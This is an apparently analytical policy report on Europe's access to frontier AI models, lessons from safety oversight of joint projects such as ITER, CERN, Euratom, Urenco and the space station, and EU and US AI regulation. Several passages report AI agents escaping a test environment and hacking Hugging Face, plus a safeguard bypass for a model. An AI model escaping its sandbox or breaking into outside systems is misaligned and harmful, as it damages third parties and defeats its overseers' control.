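The office has started slowly partly because it prefers to try technical talks first and partly because it has limited capacity. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The law may also leave a gap before release. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the case fell into a grey area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

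### Security reasons and fears of dependence

Anthropic had a good reason to release Mythos to a small group first. In early June it said that it lacked safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. Unauthorised users had got into Mythos through private channels soon after its launch, which supports keeping the group small but also shows that doing so does not guarantee secrecy. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so a long wait could use up most of the time defenders had to prepare.

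The June order is harder to justify on the public evidence. A method of bypassing safeguards works for anyone who knows it, so excluding foreigners removes only some of the possible attackers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw, and the government may have known more than it disclosed.

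The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, argues in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that the episode turned a "kill switch" from a hypothetical threat into a real one. The Council points out that hosting data and chips in France would not stop an American company from cutting off its service. It wants public buyers to favour European suppliers and governments to set aside part of their shared computing capacity for frontier research.

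The Council also treats warnings about catastrophic AI risk as a strategy that lets a few large firms keep control of the technology. That argument fits Mythos badly, because British tests by a body with no commercial interest gave independent evidence that the model was dangerous. A model can be risky to distribute and still give too much power to the government that controls it.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that Europe is "queuing" for access and that Washington can close the queue overnight. It calls for an AI Office that can test models' offensive cyber abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports. This would be much cheaper than building a rival to Mythos. But the office would still need access to closed models, so testing would reduce Europe's dependence on developers' judgement more than its dependence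 on their permission.

Buying from a second American company offers limited protection, because in June Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The French bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral had already begun work on a European alternative. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing capacity with countries such as Canada and Britain (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Such a project would revive the disputes over sites and shares.

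### Coordination failure or little leverage?

A failure to coordinate cannot fully explain Europe's struggle for access, because EU members did not control much of what they wanted. Anthropic owned the model, and the US government could stop the company from serving foreigners. A united EU would still have faced White House opposition in May and lost Fable 5 in June.

Britain is the best evidence for the other side, because it had access from the start despite having a much smaller market than the EU. But acting as a single national government was not enough, since Germany's agency approached Anthropic alone and got only talks. Britain's more important advantage was probably its testing institute, which had skills that Anthropic could use. The institute later helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

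Britain's expertise got it early access, but did not protect it against Washington. British hospitals, companies and researchers lost Fable 5 in June, according to the MP Al Carns, and Techzine reports that the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1.

A weaker version of the coordination argument is more convincing. The EU's members could together have paid for a testing body as capable as Britain's and a secure place to run dangerous models, but in April neither was ready. Each member could leave the expense to the others, as NATO's smaller allies often did, and the resulting underinvestment built up over years before Mythos existed. There is no public evidence that governments vetoed ENISA's terms or fought over which agency should receive the model.

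Lack of leverage therefore explains the export controls and probably most of the wait for an offer. Europe's lack of preparation may explain some of the 86 days of bargaining in June and between July and September, but an unknown share of those days was due to American consultations. If a strong EU testing body could have won access in April, as Britain's did, underinvestment caused more of the delay than this account suggests.

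Washington had more leverage over Anthropic than Europe did. After the June episode, Anthropic promised the US government much more than Europe's negotiators had spent months requesting: expanded early access to its most important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing capacity for joint research.

### What the delay meant for defenders and testers

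By early June the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. European users benefited from many of the repairs without having access. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, and anyone who updated the browser got the fixes. The delay in access mattered more for software that no partner was checking, such as a payment system that a European bank had written for itself. A typical bank would probably find fewer flaws than the partners did, because many partners maintain some of the world's largest collections of code.

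Earlier access would not have removed all of that danger. According to Anthropic, checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already repairing flaws successfully with weaker models, and that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday". Governments also had work they could do without anyone's permission. According to an industry count that LaCasse cites, six of the 27 member states had still not passed national laws to apply NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. The harm from the delay is hard to measure because an undiscovered flaw leaves no record until someone exploits it.

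The harm to independent evaluation is clearer. For months EU officials had to rely on Anthropic's briefings and Britain's published tests. When Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June about how serious the bypass was, no EU body had tested the model well enough to judge who was right. ENISA's access in September only partly solved this problem, because the agency is using Mythos 5 to strengthen defences, while the AI Office is responsible for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable.

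The Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for access to advanced models, along with their planned testing platform. How the blueprint handles updates will matter a great deal. If each agreement covers only one version, ENISA will have to negotiate again whenever a developer releases a new one, and it may always be testing an older model than the one attackers and defenders elsewhere are using.

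## Whether joint projects get stronger or weaker safety oversight

Governments may watch a dangerous project more closely when they share it than when one of them runs it alone. A partner that has paid for a tenth of a reactor wants to know about its defects and has less reason than the host to keep quiet about them. Partners also bring inspectors whose careers do not depend on the host government.

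Having partners could also weaken oversight. When several governments could raise an alarm, each may assume that another will. A government that accuses a partner of poor work risks losing that partner's vote or money. Treaty bodies also tend to have legal immunity. CERN's immunities exist to stop any single member state from influencing it directly, according to Forkel-Wirth (2016), but such immunity can also keep out ordinary courts, inspectors and national regulators.

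Suppose a single national inspector finds a given fault 80 per cent of the time. If three partners check independently and each finds it 60 per cent of the time, at least one will find it 94 per cent of the time. If each partner checks less carefully because the others are also checking, and its rate falls to 30 per cent, the combined rate falls to 66 per cent. The three do better than the single inspector as long as each finds the fault more than about 42 per cent of the time, though finding it achieves little unless someone can then stop the work.

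Five European and international cases give some idea of how safety oversight of joint projects works in practice. The important facts in each are who could stop the work, whether they were independent of the project, what information they had and whether they used that power.

### ITER: a regulator that said no

The governments that founded ITER, the fusion reactor in southern France, made it answer to an outside regulator for nuclear safety. Article 14 of their agreement requires ITER to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, according to the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations*. France's nuclear safety authority (ASN until 2025, when it became part of a larger body, ASNR) therefore regulates ITER as a French nuclear installation.

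ASN's strongest tool is the hold point, a step that an operator may not take until the regulator agrees. In 2013 ASN set one before the assembly of ITER's tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that will hold the hot fuel. The tokamak's steel vacuum vessel has nine sectors, each 17 metres tall, which welders must join to within a fraction of a millimetre. Once welded, the sectors are very hard to take apart.

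ITER asked for permission in February 2021, and ASN (2022) refused on 25 January 2022. It found that ITER expected more neutrons over the machine's life than the design allowed for, and that its radiation maps did not properly account for materials becoming radioactive. ITER had not finished designing the shielding, and heavier shielding would put more weight on the concrete slab under the reactor. ITER's model of the slab left out recent design changes and existing damage, including places where the slab had come away from its earthquake bearings. The first two sectors also had the wrong dimensions, so ASN could not be sure that the planned welds would work. It urged ITER not to do anything to them that would be hard to reverse.

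Those two sectors were contributions in kind from South Korea. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear* (2022) attributed the problem to damage during shipping, though later accounts point to metal shrinking as the manufacturer welded it. South Korea was originally due to make two of the nine sectors but took over two more from Europe in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures*.

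ITER played down the refusal at first. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, its head of safety, Perrier (2022), called hold points a routine part of regulation and said this one had not affected the schedule. Alain Bécoulet, its head of engineering, told Physics Today that ASN's worries about shielding came from ITER's "overscrupulousness" in supplying a detailed model that was still changing. ITER was considering giving the regulator less detail. Bécoulet had a point, since a regulator needs a stable design to judge, but his remark also shows how much even a powerful regulator relies on what the operator chooses to send.

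Later in 2022 ITER found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields that surround the vessel. One complete module was already in the reactor pit. "We have no other solution but to remove it," said Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general (World Nuclear News, *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*). Removing it would have been far harder if welders had already joined it to its neighbour, so the hold point may have saved ITER money. But Bécoulet had not expected assembly to resume before November 2022, so ITER might have found the cracks in time anyway.

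Contractors had replaced about 11 kilometres of cooling pipe by July 2026 and finished the three-year repair campaign on 2 September, when they handed over the last repaired sector, according to the ITER Organization's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026). ITER lowered the seventh of its nine modules into the pit in late November, as Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports.

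Under the schedule that ITER presented in 2024, experiments with its full fuel mixture will start in 2039 instead of 2035, and the project will cost about €5 billion more. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024) lists the regulator's pause among the causes of the delays. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) lists the pandemic, the difficulty of making first-of-a-kind components, poor quality and over-optimistic planning, but not the pause. Most of the delay would probably have happened under any regulator, because the parts needed repair and the European Commission already expected a delay of at least 17 months before counting the effect of the pause.

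ITER still needs permission to weld, and ASNR reports that ITER planned to apply in 2026. Barabaschi (2025) writes in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* that the application requires two sets of documents, one on radiation and the supporting structure and one on the vessel itself. ITER now intends to weld all nine sectors only after they are in the pit. This makes it harder for ASNR to refuse, since a serious objection to the vessel could mean lifting several modules out again.

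ASNR has also become more flexible. ITER told it that a conclusive safety case for the machine's whole life would be difficult to produce, and proposed to demonstrate safety in stages, using what it learns in one phase to justify the next. In April 2026 ASNR exempted the vessel from pressure-equipment rules because magnetic forces, not pressure, determine its design, according to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). Both changes are defensible for a new kind of machine. There is little sign that ASNR has become lenient. After five inspections in 2025, it was still criticising how ITER handled defects and tracked design changes.

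Relying on the host's law can leave workers less protected than a partner's stricter law would. ITER planned to line its reactor vessel with beryllium, a toxic metal. Kathryn Creek, a beryllium expert who left ITER over what she said was pressure to weaken safety advice, told Physics Today that France allowed workers ten times the exposure permitted by the American and EU standard. ITER has since replaced beryllium with tungsten, partly because beryllium is toxic.

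### CERN: radiation and the end of the world

CERN's accelerators, including the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), straddle the border between France and Switzerland. Until 2010, CERN had separate agreements with the two countries, so different rules applied to the French and Swiss parts of what CERN described as technically a single entity. The Swiss were also "usually more pragmatic and less doctrinal" than the French, according to Roy (2007) in *Licensing procedure for LHC*.

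In November 2010, CERN, France and Switzerland signed an agreement on radiation protection and the safety of CERN's facilities. The agreement came into force in September 2011. It gives the two national authorities a formal monitoring role while recognising CERN's status as an international organisation, according to ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010). CERN bases its own rules on its hosts' laws and describes the agreement as a framework for discussion.

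The authorities' hold over CERN seems weaker than ASN's over ITER, and CERN does not have the status of a French nuclear installation. But the French regulator still reviewed the LHC through a licensing procedure, which the Swiss authorities followed closely. CERN also needs its hosts' goodwill for land, electricity and any future accelerator, so ignoring them would harm CERN. There is no well-known case of the authorities ordering it to stop, which could mean that the arrangement works well or that nobody has tested it.

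The LHC also raised a safety concern that no regulator was responsible for. Some critics feared that its collisions could produce microscopic black holes or an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. CERN commissioned the safety reviews itself. One group reported in 2003 and another in 2008, and four of the five physicists in the 2008 group worked at CERN. A committee of outside scientists who advise CERN's governing council then examined and endorsed the 2008 report.

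The reviewers' main argument was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Any physicist could check this, so the reviewers' lack of independence mattered less than it would have if the argument had relied on confidential data. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues later pointed out that the argument itself might contain a mistake. Suppose a safety argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously mistaken, and the chance of disaster if it is mistaken is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then at least one in ten million, even if the risk would be zero were the argument correct. Reviewers from outside the field are useful because they are less likely to share its blind spots.

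Court challenges to the collider failed. An American federal judge dismissed a case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint in 2010 because the complainant had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. In practice, only CERN and its member governments could have stopped the collider on safety grounds. They were almost certainly right not to, but the same procedure would protect poorly against a real danger that the project's own staff preferred not to see.

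### Euratom: who inspects the inspectors?

Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1958, has its own inspectors, who check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, they wanted countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five Euratom members without nuclear weapons, including West Germany, replied that Euratom already inspected them. The Soviet Union regarded Euratom's inspections as Western allies inspecting themselves.

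The two superpowers had still not resolved the disagreement by August 1967, so they left the article on inspections blank in the drafts they presented that month. The final treaty of 1968 allowed countries to make agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. Euratom could therefore negotiate for its members, but it did not sign an agreement until 1973, and the agreement did not enter into force until 1977.

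Under the settlement, Euratom kept its own inspectors, and the IAEA gained the right to verify their findings, including by taking its own measurements. Both sides had reason to be satisfied, but the arrangement duplicated work because two sets of inspectors visited the same plants. In 1992 Euratom and the IAEA agreed to share equipment and divide up routine tasks, as long as the IAEA could still reach its own conclusions.

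Euratom has stronger powers over companies than the IAEA. If a firm breaks the rules, the European Commission can put it under outside management for up to four months or withdraw its nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany, under outside management after it mistakenly exported enriched uranium to the United States. The IAEA cannot take over a factory, but it can report a country to its own board and to the UN Security Council. It is also harder to accuse of protecting European industry.

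This is the best evidence among the five cases that distrust can strengthen joint oversight. Soviet suspicion of West Germany led to a second layer of inspection that Euratom's members had not wanted. Membership also brought stricter rules for France, because Euratom requires countries with nuclear weapons to open their civil plants to inspection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not.

### Urenco: a veto that nobody could use

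At Urenco, the uranium enrichment partnership between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, all three governments had to consent before a citizen of another country could see secret information. This rule was formally stricter than those of a national programme, in which one government decides, but Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, still gained access.

From 1972 to 1975 Khan worked for FDO, a Dutch engineering firm and Urenco contractor. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, describes how the job led to the theft. Khan's clearance only allowed work up to the level "restricted", but FDO gave him secret documents because of a misunderstanding. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, and took papers home, where his wife helped translate them. He could walk freely around the production area of the Dutch plant with a writing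 pad, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him.

The Dutch never asked Britain and West Germany to consent to Khan's access. Both governments could have vetoed it, but they did not know about it because a security officer had failed to inform the three governments' joint committee. The officer later had to retire over this failure.

Nobody listened to warnings from inside FDO either, according to the opposition MP Krista van Velzen. She told the Dutch lower house in 2006 that Khan's colleague Frits Veerman had repeatedly reported his suspicions to the company's management. Khan lost his place on the centrifuge project in 1975 and left for Pakistan, and wrote to former colleagues from there, asking for more information. He could still travel to the Netherlands, where he visited a steel tube factory. Pakistan bought 6,200 of its tubes, probably for centrifuges.

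The British MP Tam Dalyell told Parliament that people in responsible positions in the Netherlands had known of the breach for four years before they told their partners (Hansard (1979)). He suspected they kept quiet because the truth was too embarrassing in a country where nuclear policy could bring down a government. Their silence probably did harm. Pakistan was buying electrical inverters from a firm in England, and Dalyell argued that if British officials had known about Khan, they would have realized sooner what the inverters were for and controlled the exports earlier.

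An internal working group of the Dutch government investigated the Khan affair in 1979. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power, the group could not establish conclusively that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on, and parliament received a heavily edited version of the report. Britain got a copy in confidence. The report itself stayed secret until December 2005, when the government released it as the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

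*Part 1* blames Dutch security rules and culture, including the lack of continuing review of staff such as Khan. Officials also assumed that anyone vetted to handle classified documents could be trusted with material useful for making a bomb, which is a different risk. In the mid-1970s, they may not yet have thought that Pakistan wanted one.

After the affair became public, the joint committee reviewed Urenco's security. In September 1979 it concluded that the rules were adequate in principle and that the partners had to apply them properly. A minister told Parliament that the committee had arranged closer monitoring, with regular reports from the security authorities of all three countries (Hansard, 1979). At that point the committee still had not received the Dutch report.

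A purely Dutch programme could have made the same mistake with Khan. The partnership increased the damage by putting German designs in a Dutch contractor's office, but it also created a consent rule that might have kept Khan out if the Dutch had followed it. The failure is therefore a warning about how partners share information more than about joint ownership. Each partner relied on the others to report their own lapses, which governments have the most reason to hide.

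### The space station: a leak and two opinions

Since 2019, air has been leaking from a small tunnel that connects Zvezda, a Russian module of the International Space Station, to a docking port. In April 2024 the leak reached about 1.7 kilograms of air a day. NASA met with its Russian partners in May and June, and afterward raised the leak to its highest category of risk.

NASA and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, could not agree on the cause or the danger. Russian engineers thought that tiny vibrations had fatigued the metal. NASA's engineers suspected a combination of causes, including air pressure, mechanical stress and the properties of the material, and they worried that the tunnel could fail catastrophically. Roscosmos did not consider that realistic. Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who chaired NASA's advisory committee on the station, said in November 2024 that the Russians believed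 it was safe to continue, the Americans believed it was not, and neither side could prove its case to the other.

No one had the authority to settle the argument. Under the station's 1998 agreement, each partner keeps control of the modules it supplied, so NASA could not order Roscosmos to seal the tunnel for good, and there is no regulator above them. Both agencies want to keep the station flying, and they found a workaround. The crew keeps the tunnel's hatch shut when nobody needs the port. When the Russians open that hatch, the Americans close the one between the two halves of the station and stay on their own side, close to the spacecraft that would take them home.

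NASA also used what power it had in June 2025, when it postponed a private crew's flight to the station to study a change in pressure after the latest repairs. If Roscosmos had owned the whole station, its more optimistic view would probably have prevailed without much public argument. NASA's scepticism made the danger better known and the crew somewhat safer, but it did not lead to a decision about the tunnel.

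### The cases compared

| Case | Who could stop the work | Independent of the project? | Information | Did they use the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | French regulator, before welding | Yes | Own inspections and ITER's documents | Yes, since 2022 |
| CERN, radiation | French and Swiss authorities, to an untested extent | Yes | Monitoring and CERN's data | No well-known case |
| CERN, collisions | CERN's member governments | No | Reviews that CERN commissioned | No, as reviewers found no danger |
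| Euratom | European Commission, against firms | Partly, with the IAEA as a check | Two sets of inspectors | Yes, in 1990 |
| Urenco | Any of the three governments, by refusing consent | No | Britain and West Germany had none until too late | No |
| Space station | Each agency, for its own modules and crew | No | Plentiful, but experts disagreed | Partly, with closed hatches and a delayed flight |

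These five cases are not a representative sample, because they are famous for a quarrel, a theft or a scare. Oversight that worked without incident and breaches that nobody discovered both leave little record. Euratom also differs from the other cases because it inspects other people's plants and does not build a machine of its own. The five cases can suggest why oversight works or fails, but not how often.

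The bigger gap is that none of these projects can be matched with a similar one that a single country ran alone. The closest match for ITER is the Flamanville power station in Normandy, which the French company EDF built under the same regulator, ASN. In 2019 ASN told EDF to repair eight faulty welds there, which EDF estimated would add about €1.5 billion to the cost. ASN was therefore strict with a French company too, which suggests that ITER's tough oversight owed more to its regulator than to its seven partners, whose contribution was to accept that regulator.

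National projects without an independent overseer have done badly as well. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, the investigators criticised NASA for leaving technical safety decisions to managers who also had to meet a schedule, and called for an independent technical authority. National projects can also lose secrets. Theodore Hall, an American physicist on the wartime American atomic bomb project, passed some to the Soviet Union, so a theft like Khan's can happen without a foreign partner or a foreign employee.

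### Conditions for strict oversight, and which of them AI programmes meet

In these cases, the kind of project did not reliably predict how strong its safety oversight was. CERN and ITER are both scientific treaty organisations, yet a regulator could halt ITER, while CERN itself reviewed the most alarming claim about its collider. Legal immunity need not prevent outside oversight, because the governments that grant it can make exceptions, as they did for ITER.

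Oversight was strict where the overseer could block a hard-to-reverse step, did not need the project to succeed, and could gather its own information. ITER's regulator met all three conditions, though it relied on ITER for much of its information. Outside certifiers were in a similar position when they delayed the A400M aircraft. Urenco's partners could refuse permission but lacked information. NASA was informed about the Russian module but had no power over it. Suspicion between partners helped most where a rule turned it into a right to inspect, as at Euratom. Without such a rule, suspicion led to an argument on the space station. Urenco had no such rule either, and its partners were not suspicious enough to act.

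The EU's AI gigafactories only partly meet these conditions. Each site must pass a technical audit, which resembles a hold point, but the auditors will check whether the machines work, and nobody has to approve a large training run before it starts. The public funders can veto moving critical assets out of the EU, a step that would be hard to reverse, but they want the site to succeed.

On paper, the EU's AI Office can get more information than Urenco's partners could, because it can demand access to models. But it is part of the Commission, so it is not fully independent of the gigafactory programme. Its powers also largely begin when a developer releases a model, and someone could steal the weights or run a dangerous test before then.

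Project Tapestry, the plan for members to train a shared model at separate sites, is further from meeting the conditions. Its version records would give reviewers better information than Britain and West Germany had about Khan, but when its organisers met in May 2026, they had not decided who could reject a member's changes. The project also plans to guarantee that members cannot lose the model, so no overseer could make a member stop using its copy.

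## How federations divide the power to regulate AI

An overseer's independence depends partly on which level of government employs it. A member's inspectors may be reluctant to hurt a local employer, and the central government's inspectors may be reluctant to hurt its own programme. The EU has settled by law which level regulates what, though many of the regulators are not ready. In the United States, the federal government and the states are still fighting over who may regulate frontier models.

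### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, including "high-risk" ones such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. If a Spanish bank buys a credit-scoring tool that another company built on an American model, the AI Office is responsible for the model and a Spanish authority for the tool.

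The Act sets one standard for the whole market, so members generally cannot add stricter duties for developers. But they have some protection against lax enforcement by other members, because a national authority can restrict a dangerous system on its own territory even if the company is based elsewhere. If another member objects within three months, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified.

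The EU's data protection law puts the country where a company has its main European base in charge of cross-border cases, so Ireland became the lead regulator for many American technology firms. In 2023 the Irish authority did not propose to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The board of European regulators overruled it, and the fine came to €1.2 billion.

Many EU members have been slow to set up national enforcement of the AI Act. Each had to name its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a briefing from the European Parliament's research service saying that only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point by March 2026. This count may exaggerate the problem, because a government can have a working authority before it completes the notification.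 Denmark, however, had still not appointed a national supervisor when duties to label chatbots and deepfakes took effect in August 2026, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), so Danes had no national body to complain to if those duties were breached.

The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had only 36 people when the Office's enforcement powers began. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) by the Czech site AI Founders. The site expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints rather than inspect companies systematically.

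The Commission has opened three channels that suit this approach. The first takes complaints from the public. The second is for companies that build products on someone else's model and think its developer has not given them the required information. The third lets people who work with AI developers report violations confidentially. The office has few other ways to learn about problems that a developer does not disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU learned from "a corporate blog post" that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

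The office sent requests for information in August, but there is no public record of it fining a developer or ordering a model off the market. Four months is a short time for a regulator to gather evidence and hear the company's side, so this is weak evidence of how strict the office will be.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as machinery by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply while technical standards and national authorities were missing, so member states that were slow to set up their authorities contributed to the delay.

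From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The amendments did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, so the delay has little direct effect on oversight of frontier developers.

Some supervision moved to the centre. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise an application if the same company made both the application and its underlying model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making this power exclusive and extending it to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This would let one team examine a chatbot and its model together, instead of the office testing the model while up to 27 authorities test the chatbot, but it would also give a small office more work.

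### Why military AI is outside the Act

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whatever kind of organisation does the work, including a private contractor working for an intelligence service. The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, excluded only systems for military purposes. The member governments added defence and national security in their common position of December 2022 and kept the wider wording in the final negotiations with the Parliament a year later. France was among the strongest supporters of a broad exclusion.

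The governments had a legal argument because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. They also had reason to want clear wording after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a government could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when it made telecoms companies keep or hand over data. A broad exclusion makes a similar ruling on AI less likely.

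The division reflects what members valued. Few had a leading developer of general-purpose models, so most lost little by giving the Commission power over those models. Every member had armed forces and security services, and some did not want Brussels or their neighbours to examine how these used AI.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers only AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. A developer that sells a model to the public must follow the Act even if an army uses the same model, and a military system comes under the Act if someone later puts it to civilian use. A model that several defence ministries trained only for themselves would probably fall outside the Act. The exclusion refers to AI systems rather than models, but the duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer puts a model on the market, which the ministries would not do. The strategic projects with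 the most dangerous uses could therefore have no EU-level safety regulator unless member states created one.

### Can the Commission police models it helps to build?

The European Commission promotes Europe's AI gigafactories and, through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act's rules on the models that companies train there. The Act does not exempt a commercial model just because public money paid for some of the computing. Its exemption for models that a laboratory develops and uses solely for scientific research could cover some of the public projects on these machines.

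The Commission therefore has the legal power, but it also has a reason to hesitate. Suppose a European company rents half of a gigafactory and the AI Office finds that its model gives useful help with cyberattacks. If the office ordered the company to withdraw the model, the site could lose its largest customer and a flagship programme could look like a failure. The same order against an American company with its own data centres would not harm the programme. The office could therefore be too lenient towards European developers, and people could suspect it, fairly or not, of being harsher on foreign ones.

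The United States had this problem with nuclear power from 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission became responsible for both promoting and regulating commercial reactors. Critics came to believe that it neglected safety for the sake of the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The comparison is not exact, because the American agency was much closer to the reactor industry than the European Commission is to AI developers, most of which train their leading models outside Europe. The European Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating AI will grow if the gigafactories succeed.

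The AI Act's scientific panel and the AI Office's power to appoint outside evaluators provide some check on the office. Courts offer less protection against leniency, because a developer can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, but a citizen who thinks the office should have acted will usually struggle to get a hearing. Publishing evaluations would help outsiders notice if the office treated similar models differently.

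Giving the job to member governments would shift the conflict to them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. A government hosting a gigafactory would have even more to lose from binding rules.

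### State laws on frontier models in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, so states have written their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

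New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so officials get better information but no power to block a release. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, reports in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that Illinois's legislature had also passed a frontier-model bill by early June 2026.

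California has also used its general powers. In mid-November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' escapes and hacks during the summer. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations and answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. The conduct California is pursuing falls into a gap in the EU's AI Act, which generally exempts testing before release.

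### Federal attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. A president cannot preempt state law just by issuing an order, so most attempts since 2025 to block state AI laws have involved either persuading Congress to preempt them or making them more costly for states to keep.

| Date | Attempt | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
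|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Renewed Republican proposal | Block enforcement of state AI laws | Congress did not pass it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Sue states and withhold some broadband money | In force, but no court ruling yet against a state AI law |
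| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation only |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Bar state laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors moved on to a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
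| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Set national rules for frontier developers and bar new state duties in three areas | Not law, and under revision |

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported the second attempt, about four months after the Senate vote. The executive order followed within weeks. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes another tactic, direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

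Six months after the president warned states not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But Colorado retreated after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes the federal campaign, complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

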